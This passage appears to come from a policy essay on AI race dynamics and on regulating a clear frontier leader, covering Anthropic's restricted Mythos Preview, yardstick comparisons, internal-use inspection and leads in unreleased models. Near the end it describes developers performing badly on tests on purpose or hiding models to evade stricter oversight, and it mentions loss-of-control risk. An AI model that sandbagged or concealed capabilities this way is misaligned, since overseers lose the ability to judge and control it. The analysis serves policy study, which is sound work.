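|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.75% | 2.75% |
| 1 year | 55% | 2.35% | 2.59% |
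| 2 years | 75% | 1.54% | 2.03% |
| 3 years | 88% | 0.89% | 1.31% |

A company with a year's lead loses only a slightly smaller share of its value from a month's delay than a company level with its rivals. The delay lowers the leader's chance of winning by about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the level company, because speed matters most when the odds are close to even. But the leader is worth a third more, so the loss is a smaller share of its value. The higher value also means the leader would lose more in a catastrophe.

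A leader that still caused a third of the industry's hazard would delay by a month only if the same delay by all three companies would lower cumulative hazard by at least about 0.07. The threshold is 0.0825 for a company level with its rivals and 0.0025 under a common rule. On these numbers, a company with a clear lead would still move much faster than the industry would jointly choose.

The result depends heavily on Gan's assumed value of k, which measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning. If k were four times as large, a year's lead would give a 95% chance of the prize. A month's delay would then reduce the leader's expected winnings by 1.4%, compared with more than 10% for a company level with its rival. Armstrong and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the fastest team always wins. A lead therefore allows the most caution when being first is decisive, which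 is also when close rivals have the strongest reason to race.

### Whether followers take risks or give up

A leader also has to consider how its rivals will react to being behind. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which 338 people played in pairs, gives some evidence. An unsafe move took a player half a step further than a safe one, and the player who was ahead at the end won 100 units. Each round also paid between 0.6 and 2.4 units, but a game lasted nine rounds on average, so most of the money was in the final prize.

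A player's risk of a setback was the group's maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, someone who chose unsafe half the time had a 30% risk of losing everything. This risk applied only to players who won or tied, which may have encouraged those who were losing to choose unsafe. In reality, an accident can hurt a company that is behind as much as one that is ahead.

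The researchers analyzed 2,888 decisions from the second round onward. When both players had just moved safely, each full step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of a player choosing the unsafe option next. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers excluded players' first moves (p = 0.113).

However, when a player had just made an unsafe move against a safe opponent, each step of lead was associated with about 19% higher odds of another unsafe move. Some leaders may have kept taking risks because earlier risks had worked. The paper's title attributes unsafe development to falling behind, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. An opponent's unsafe move predicted unsafe play more reliably than a player's position did.

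*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with frontier language models, whose strategies were more extreme than people's. If companies let AI systems make development decisions, the companies might react more extremely to falling behind.

Older economic theory predicts the opposite for followers who are far behind. Fudenberg and Koh cite patent-race models from the 1980s in which these laggards give up, because research costs money and they have little chance of winning. The leader can then slow down without fear of being overtaken.

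Neither of the newer studies tests this prediction, because players in the experiment couldn't save money by dropping out and development has no direct cost in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Training a frontier model costs enough that a company far behind might plausibly give up, but so far companies in that position have kept going. xAI was more than eight months behind in April 2026, and in July, under the name SpaceXAI, it released a model six points behind first place on the Artificial Analysis index. One possible reason is that, by Gan's figures, even a company a year behind loses almost as much from a month's delay as a company that is level with its rival.

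### What makes a lead shrink or grow

A rival can catch up by copying, for example by distilling the leader's best model if the leader sells access to it. According to ChatAI's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Restricted Mythos 5 Model* (2026), the safeguards on Fable 5 reroute some requests related to distillation, as well as requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. Keeping a model internal protects it better, but the leader then gives up sales.

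Theft could close a gap quickly, because someone who stole a model's parameters would immediately have the leader's current model, though not necessarily the knowledge needed to build the next one. Staff who change companies take some of that knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A leader that plans to use its lead for a long delay therefore has to expect to lose some of that lead even if no rival's own research speeds up.

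AI systems that do AI research could have the opposite effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the company's technical staff thought the model made them about four times as productive as they were without AI. The company estimated that its overall progress was less than twice as fast, because researchers still need computing power to test promising ideas. It thought doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

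These estimates are rough. The survey was an informal poll with 130 responses, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The same article cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who calculates that a fourfold gain in productivity would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast.

If Greenblatt's figure is right and the leader's rival gets no help from AI, the leader makes as much progress in a year as would have taken 21 months at the old pace, while the rival makes 12 months' worth. A two-month lead would then grow to 11 months.

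In practice, the rival would probably soon have a similar model. If it reaches the same point two months after the leader and then speeds up just as much, the leader is ahead by:

2 × 1.75 = 3.5 months of progress at the old pace

The rival also works 1.75 times as fast now, so it can cover that distance in two months. Automated research has widened the gap between the companies' models without giving the leader any more time for a safety delay. The lead in time grows only if the leader also gains something its rival can't get on the same schedule, such as more computing power bought with higher profits.

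Anthropic's evidence from April doesn't show that automated research had let it pull away from its rivals. Its models had started improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company placed the break in the trend. But after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Staff had also credited Mythos Preview with several major discoveries, and each contribution turned out to be smaller than they first thought or of a different kind.

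### The withholding of Claude Mythos

Anthropic had a chance to use a lead for safety in spring 2026, when it decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic offered it only to selected partners that maintain important software, so they could find and fix such weaknesses first. The company's safety policy didn't require it to restrict the release.

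| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and limits access to partners |
| April 16 | Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model |
| By May 13 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with similar hacking ability, is generally available |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public |

Mythos Preview was far ahead of Anthropic's own earlier models. Forecasting AI Futures estimates that in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6, the company made as much progress as its previous trend would have produced in six to nine months. Opus 4.7 then returned to the old trend, so the jump may have been an exception.

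The lead over other companies was much shorter, at least in hacking. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, Mythos Preview passed 68.6% of the expert-level hacking tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute, compared with 52.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 then passed 71.4%.

Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out on May 13 that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. He also cited an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did equally well with more guidance from its user. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos at this task at most five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos and 11 weeks after Anthropic's staff started using it.

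Copying is unlikely to explain how quickly GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in cyber attack tests, since the public had no access to Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees hacking ability emerge as a by-product of better programming and autonomy. If a company withholds a model because of one dangerous skill, its rivals may therefore soon develop the same skill without trying to.

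Anthropic soon pulled ahead. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated break-in at a company in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. The newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulated attack.

The decision delayed public access to a model of this class by nine weeks from the announcement, or 15 weeks from the start of internal use. Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* because the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious weaknesses, but defenders had only about five weeks with it before a comparable model was generally available.

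The delay seems to have done Anthropic little harm. It kept selling other models, and Fable 5 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out. Anthropic said Fable 5 also beat the competing OpenAI and Google models on every benchmark (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic also didn't rush to respond to GPT-5.5, since almost four more weeks passed between Schneier's post and the release of Fable 5. This suggests that even a company with close rivals can sometimes delay a release by a couple of months without much harm.

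There is no sign that Anthropic slowed development. The public waited 15 weeks for the model, but staff could use the early version widely after a 24-hour safety review, the company's first of this kind. They then used it extensively in their daily work while Anthropic developed its successors.

Anthropic's policy requires both a lead and a significant risk to trigger a delay. In April the company judged catastrophic risks to be low, so even a much longer lead would not have triggered one.

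## Regulating a single clear leader

A company with a clear lead can delay for safety without losing that lead, but it may decide not to. A regulator that wants to require the delay has some advantages over one facing close rivals. It has only one company to bind and inspect, and that company can't argue that a competitor is about to release something equally dangerous.

Waiting also costs a clear leader a smaller share of its profit. Take the earlier made-up example of a $6 billion model that earns $400 million a week at the frontier and $100 million a week for 16 weeks afterward. When rivals could overtake it after 16 weeks, a four-week review of that model alone cost four fifths of the profit. If rivals need a year, the profit without a review is:

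52 × $400 million + 16 × $100 million − $6 billion = $16.4 billion

The review still costs $1.6 billion, but that is now only a tenth of the profit.

On the other hand, the regulator loses its best source of comparison and can't check what the leader says against what similar companies achieve. Government agencies that depend on the leader's models may also hesitate to suspend them, because no other company sells a replacement.

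### Judging companies by each other

Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, studied local monopolies such as utilities. If a regulator sets a company's price according to its own costs, the company has little reason to cut them. Shleifer proposed basing the price on the costs of identical companies elsewhere, so that each company keeps whatever it saves and the regulator learns what costs are achievable without having to work them out.

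The same method could work for safety testing. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and each model gives dangerous help in 12 of 10,000 tests. Removing n of these failures costs a company n² × $5 million, so each removal costs more than the last. The regulator doesn't know this formula and can't tell whether a company with 12 failures is careless or doing its best. It charges each company $100 million for every failure above the average of the other two, and pays it $100 million for every failure below that average.

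Removing the tenth failure costs $95 million and removing the eleventh costs $105 million, so each company removes ten. The table shows this outcome and what happens if the companies secretly agree to do no safety work.

| | Failures left | Safety spending | Charge or payment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three compete | 2 | $500 million | None | −$500 million |
| All three do nothing | 12 | None | None | $0 |
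| One breaks the agreement | 2 | $500 million | Receives $1 billion | +$500 million |
| The two that keep to it | 12 | None | Each pays $500 million | −$500 million |

If all three do nothing, the regulator sees three equal results and may conclude that 12 failures is the best anyone can manage. A company that breaks the agreement gains $500 million once, but it loses the $500 million saving on every later model if the others respond by competing. The companies would learn who had cheated from the regulator's own test results.

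A flat charge for every failure would create the same incentive, and the companies couldn't avoid it by all doing nothing. But they would also pay for failures that nobody knows how to prevent, and would press the regulator to keep the charge low. Comparing the companies with each other avoids penalizing them for difficulties they share.

An experiment suggests that companies collude more when a regulator compares them more strictly. In *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2003) had pairs of participants play regulated monopolies under one of two rules. The strict rule limited each company's price to the other's cost, and the mild rule limited it to the average of both companies' costs. In theory, competing companies would have a cost of 4 under the strict rule and 13.1 under the mild one, and colluding companies would have a cost of 20 under either.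 In practice, participants colluded more under the strict rule, and society ended up worse off than under the mild one. Companies had much more to gain from colluding under the strict rule, because competition left each with a payoff of only 144, compared with 353 under the mild rule and 400 from collusion.

Tangerås, in *Collusion-Proof Yardstick Competition*, finds that a regulator can design a scheme that resists collusion by giving stronger incentives to the most productive companies and weaker ones to the least productive. Any scheme also needs results that officials can compare, so AI companies would have to run the same tests under the same conditions. Regulators such as Ofwat, which oversees water companies in England and Wales, compare quality and environmental impact as well as costs, but supplying the data is a burden on companies (Oxera, 2018).

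The method doesn't work when one company's model has no equal. Suppose the leader's model can plan break-ins that its rivals' models can't attempt, and it fails 30 tests of this ability. The rivals' models fail none because they lack the ability. Under the comparison rule, the leader owes $3 billion, but the regulator still doesn't know how many of the 30 failures the leader could have prevented. If the regulator leaves those tests out, it ignores the leader's most dangerous ability, and the leader looks as safe as its rivals.

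Shleifer's method can adjust for visible differences between companies, but the regulator can only learn how large the adjustment should be if several companies have the new ability. Comparing the leader with its own earlier models would give the company a reason to improve slowly, because each improvement would tighten the next standard. The regulator therefore has to judge a clear leader by an absolute standard, such as a fixed limit or a safety case, and needs much more direct information to do this well.

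### Duties for named companies

One option is to name the companies whose failure would do the most damage and give them additional duties. Since 2011, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, has published a list of globally important banks, which must hold more capital than other banks. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the European Commission similarly names large platforms as "gatekeepers", based mainly on their size and number of users. Gatekeepers must follow rules on matters such as how they treat competitors. The Commission named the first six in September 2023.

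Ball and Ramakrishnan think finance is a better model for frontier AI than medicine. A drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Their sample law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. They warn against choosing which companies to cover based on whether their AI has dangerous abilities, since companies would then have a reason not to look for those abilities.

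Naming a company as the leader lets a regulator give it stricter duties without burdening smaller developers. Naming alone doesn't slow the company, but the duties could include a limit on its pace of development. The process may be too slow, because EU gatekeepers get six months to comply after the Commission names them, and AI models can improve a great deal in that time. Naming a company may also suggest that the government considers it too important to fail, which could make the company less careful.

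### Approval and inspection of internal use

A clear leader can keep its best model for its own research without losing customers to a rival's better model, so a regulator who controls only releases may have little effect on the leader. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that outsiders learn about released models from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, but have none of these sources for a model used only inside the company. Internal models can also be more dangerous than released ones, because some have no training to refuse harmful requests and some can change the company's code or start training runs.

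Current laws cover companies' internal use of their models only loosely. California and New York require companies to summarize risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that the laws don't define how "extensively" a company must use a model before some duties apply. The EU AI Act may cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but the line between such use and exempt research is unclear.

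Nuclear power offers a precedent for stronger oversight. American regulators station inspectors at nuclear plants and give them real-time access to monitoring data. AI inspectors could similarly watch how the leader uses its models and approve each model before it begins work on a successor. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators placed inside the company and proposes a law requiring such evaluators.

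Amodei also suggests a waiting period after training, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a new model to develop a more capable one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach the most dangerous capabilities, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days.

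The actual delay would be shorter still, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research 25% faster, 90 days of work with the old model would take 72 days with the new one.

| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 25% faster | 3 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| Four times as fast | 10 or 11 days | 67 or 68 days |

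A waiting period therefore slows development most when AI contributes most to research. This is useful, but a 14-day wait would give evaluators little time to find problems. Six such waits would delay the leader by only about two months, even if each new model made research four times as fast.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes requiring companies to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. He argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to use for developing stronger AI. An Anthropic spokesperson made a related point to Axios, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

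Patel's rule would greatly improve oversight, since millions of people would use each model before the company could build on it. But a model that behaves well for trusted staff might still help a criminal make a weapon once released. Patel would let companies take the time to build safeguards before release, and would allow public models to refuse advanced AI research. Releasing the model would still show rivals what is possible and might let them train on its answers, so the leader would lose some of its advantage.

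The main danger of internal approval is that officials might use it badly. Inspectors with that much access could leak secrets or come to see the company's interests as their own, and a president could use the approval power to control the only company at the frontier.

### Security requirements

Because theft could quickly end a lead, a regulator could require the company to restrict access to its models and research methods, screen staff and isolate its most sensitive computers. Defense contractors must meet similar requirements before they can handle classified information.

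*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report finding that companies may need their own government's help to stop a determined foreign government from stealing a model. A government can more easily help one company than five. If there are several close rivals, a thief can target the least protected one, so every company has to meet the security standard.

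Security measures can slow the leader slightly. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to allow for more security. These measures do more to slow followers who would otherwise copy the leader's work. But strict secrecy makes it harder for employees to raise concerns and for outside researchers to test the company's claims, so the law would have to protect their ability to do so.

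### Compulsory sharing

Requiring the leader to share its safety findings would help followers avoid dangers it has already discovered. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an organization to exchange lessons from accidents and near misses. A regulator could require the AI leader to report similar lessons, including methods that failed, and could then pass them to other developers.

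Sharing safety findings would have little direct effect on the leader's pace, but it could speed up followers if the findings also made models more capable. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes, and it also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. The regulator could delay or limit the release of such findings, though it might struggle to recognize them.

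A stronger rule would force the leader to share the technology itself. In 1956, a settlement with the US government required AT&T to license its existing patents without charge. A similar order for AI could require the leader to license its training methods or let competitors use its best model at a fair price. That would spread the benefits and weaken the leader's control, but it would also help competitors catch up and give more people access to dangerous abilities. A regulator could instead require the leader to give access only to safety researchers and people who defend important systems, as Anthropic did voluntarily with Mythos Preview.

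### Competition remedies

If a leader broke competition law, a court could ban exclusive contracts, order it to share data or split it up. These remedies usually take years. The US government sued AT&T in 1974, and the company broke up in 1984. The government sued Google over its search business in 2020, and in September 2025 a judge ordered Google to share some search data but refused to make it sell the Chrome browser. In that time, an AI company could gain and lose the lead several times, or its lead could become permanent.

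A break-up would be especially risky in AI because each new company could take a copy of the same model, leaving no capability gap between them. On Gan's numbers, a company with no rivals would slow down as much as an industry under a common rule, so the chance of catastrophe would be 6%, compared with 53% for two racing companies. That comparison leaves out foreign rivals and the dangers of having only one company.

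Courts and regulators could take milder steps that don't create another frontier developer. They could stop the leader from buying competitors, favoring its own products or signing exclusive deals for chips. If several companies can sell products based on the leader's model on equal terms, customers get some choice without another race to train models, though the leader would still decide what the model can do.

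### A state-backed project

A government could also take control of frontier development. The Manhattan Project is the usual precedent, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is just as relevant. It put nuclear materials and their production under government control, and Congress did not let private companies build reactors under license until 1954.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the Defense Production Act might allow something similar for AI. A president could require companies to accept government contracts, and could direct so much computing power to a central project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the law allows this without approval from Congress or the courts is disputed.

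Her design would give a board of technical experts legal power to approve or reject each new training run. Senior officials and technical staff could each trigger an emergency pause. Staff would report to the board at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed any of the abilities on a list. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying a US intelligence system that, in its first year, cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

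A central project would end the race among domestic companies and could slow down whenever the board thought it necessary. It could also go faster than any company if its purpose was to beat China. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), who favor an international halt, judge that an American national project would carry a low risk of misuse, because fewer people would have the technology, but a high risk of loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule. They judge that today's light regulation carries a high risk of loss of control and misuse, and a medium risk of war and lasting authoritarian rule.

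The greatest danger is that nobody independent would oversee the project. A government is somewhat independent of a company it regulates, but it would be checking its own work if it owned the project. Congress could give the board members fixed terms and require outside audits, although secrecy would weaken both protections.

### Slowing one company can restore the race

A limit that applies only to the leader reduces its lead. If a company is 12 months ahead and has to stop for ten, its closest rival will be two months behind when it starts again. The regulator has gained ten months for safety work, but the two companies now have the same incentives to race as any close rivals. Subsidies for followers, compulsory licensing and break-ups can also create close rivals, but without gaining any time for safety work.

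One solution is to tie the delay to a capability level instead of a company. Suppose every developer must spend six months on safety work when its model reaches a certain level. The leader reaches it in January 2028 and resumes development in July. A follower 12 months behind reaches it in January 2029 and resumes that July, so the leader is still a year ahead. If the leader has shared its safety findings, the regulator could shorten the follower's delay.

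This works only for developers the regulator can reach. A foreign company could pass the same level without stopping, so the leader's lead over foreign rivals would still limit the total delay.

Amodei writes that a company can do more to raise safety standards when it is ahead, because others follow its example, but that its lead also speeds up the field. A regulator that protects a cautious leader could therefore be protecting the company that is making its rivals move faster.

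### Concentration of power

A company far ahead of its rivals could become hard for any government to control. It would know more about the technology than its regulator and could hire away the regulator's best staff. If government agencies used its models to defend their networks, it could put serious pressure on the government by threatening to withdraw them. Karpf notes that Anthropic has told investors its potential market is worth $30 trillion, about the size of the US economy. A company that earned even a small part of that could spend heavily on lobbying.

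According to Mills, some people in the industry already see a solution to safety problems in which the leading companies keep their most powerful models in-house and sell only products based on them. This could prevent misuse by outsiders, but a few executives would decide who benefits from the most capable AI. Employees at more than one company told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

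In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, Frazier (2026) argues that governments should prevent this concentration by helping more companies reach the frontier. He compares AI to the nineteenth-century telegraph, which Western Union dominated in the United States. A ten-word telegram cost 38 cents there, while a 20-word telegram cost 25 cents in England, where he thinks competition served customers better. He also argues that a few companies can more easily capture their regulator, and that strict rules can lock in existing methods by treating unfamiliar ones as more dangerous.

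Frazier would open public datasets, fund shared research on training and safety, and build public computing centers for researchers and start-ups. He expects customers to choose safer models if they have enough information and choice. He concedes that having more companies at the frontier could make loss of control or theft more likely, but he considers stagnation certain if there are only a few.

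The argument about regulatory capture applies well to a clear leader, since officials with only one company to learn from may write their rules around its methods. The comparison with the telegraph is weaker because high telegraph prices did damage that a later technology could undo, whereas a catastrophe might be permanent. Customers may also pay little to protect other people. Public computing centers and shared safety research could still help by giving the government its own experts, without necessarily creating more companies racing at the frontier.

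### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | With close rivals | With a clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and audits | Officials can compare companies | Officials need direct access to judge the reports |
| Comparing safety results | Works unless companies collude | Fails, because no other model is comparable |
| Approval before release | Fair if every company waits equally | Costs the leader little, but it can keep its best model internal |
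| Approval and inspection of internal use | Slows development, but has to cover every company | Gives the most direct control with one company to inspect |
| Speed limit | Needs a common rule | Can start with one company, but uses up its lead |
| Liability and insurance | Improve safeguards but rarely justify a long delay | Similar, with somewhat less pressure from rivals |
| Sharing the prize | Can greatly reduce the pressure to race | Has little effect |
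| Joint pause | Helps if it is legal and verified | Matters less, because the leader can pause alone |
| Security requirements | A thief can target the weakest company | Protect the time that the lead provides |
| Sharing safety findings | Makes every company safer | Helps followers avoid known dangers, but may speed them up |
| Competition remedies | Keep companies from merging | Can restore a close race |
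| State-backed project | Ends the domestic race, but has to combine several companies | Easier to set up, but concentrates power further |

### Rules that change with the gap

Since several instruments work well in only one of these situations, a law could contain two sets of rules and switch between them. With close rivals, the regulator would rely on common limits, simultaneous reviews and comparisons between companies. When one company pulled ahead, it would also have to accept resident inspectors, get approval for internal use and strengthen its security. Followers would face the same safety requirements when they reached the leader's level. The disclosure laws now in force in California and the EU impose the same duties regardless of how far ahead the leading company is.

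The law would have to define the gap precisely, because different methods give different answers. For example, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four months and by an average of eight points on its index. The frontier has recently advanced by an average of about 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take seven months. A company could count as a clear leader under one method and a close rival under the other.

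Because the leading company can change several times a year, the rules shouldn't switch after every release. For example, the stricter duties could begin when a company had been at least nine months ahead in three monthly tests in a row, and end only when its lead fell below six months. Regulators would have to hire and vet inspectors beforehand, because doing so after a company pulled ahead could take longer than its lead lasted.

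A leader close to the nine-month threshold could make its lead look smaller by postponing a release, deliberately performing badly on tests or licensing a model to a competitor. Reporting duties based on research spending would be hard to avoid, and the regulator could then measure the gap with its own tests.

### Leads in unreleased models

Public rankings cover only released models, so they can miss the lead that matters most. More than two dozen people told Mills about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI over unreleased models, and her sources said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. One sign of this is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented using an unreleased version of Claude.

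A small difference between what companies hold back can hide a large lead. Suppose company A's public model is one month ahead of company B's. A's best internal model is eight months ahead of its public one, and B's is two months ahead of its own. The true gap is:

1 + 8 − 2 = 7 months

If B holds back eight months of progress and A only two, B is five months ahead, even though the public ranking puts A first.

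Patel expects companies to hold back more as AI speeds up research. Preparing a model for the public takes work on safeguards, interfaces and legal questions that could otherwise go into building the next model. New releases may also provoke a public or government reaction if they threaten jobs. And a company that believes it can reach superintelligence first may care little about a few more months of sales.

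Kwon and Casper say regulators face a circular problem, because they need information to know where to look but can get that information only by investigating. A 2025 federal bill, for example, would have let officials request a company's code, data and models, but they would first have had to know which company to investigate. Electricity use, chip purchases and unexpected scientific results offer clues, though none reveals how capable a model is.

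Inspectors could avoid the problem by running the same confidential tests every month on the best internal model of each developer above the spending threshold. The regulator would publish only whether the gap had passed the legal limit, so rivals wouldn't learn much about each other's methods. But inspectors would depend on each developer to show them its best model unless they could check how it was using its chips. A developer that hid a model could stay under the lighter rules while its lead grew.
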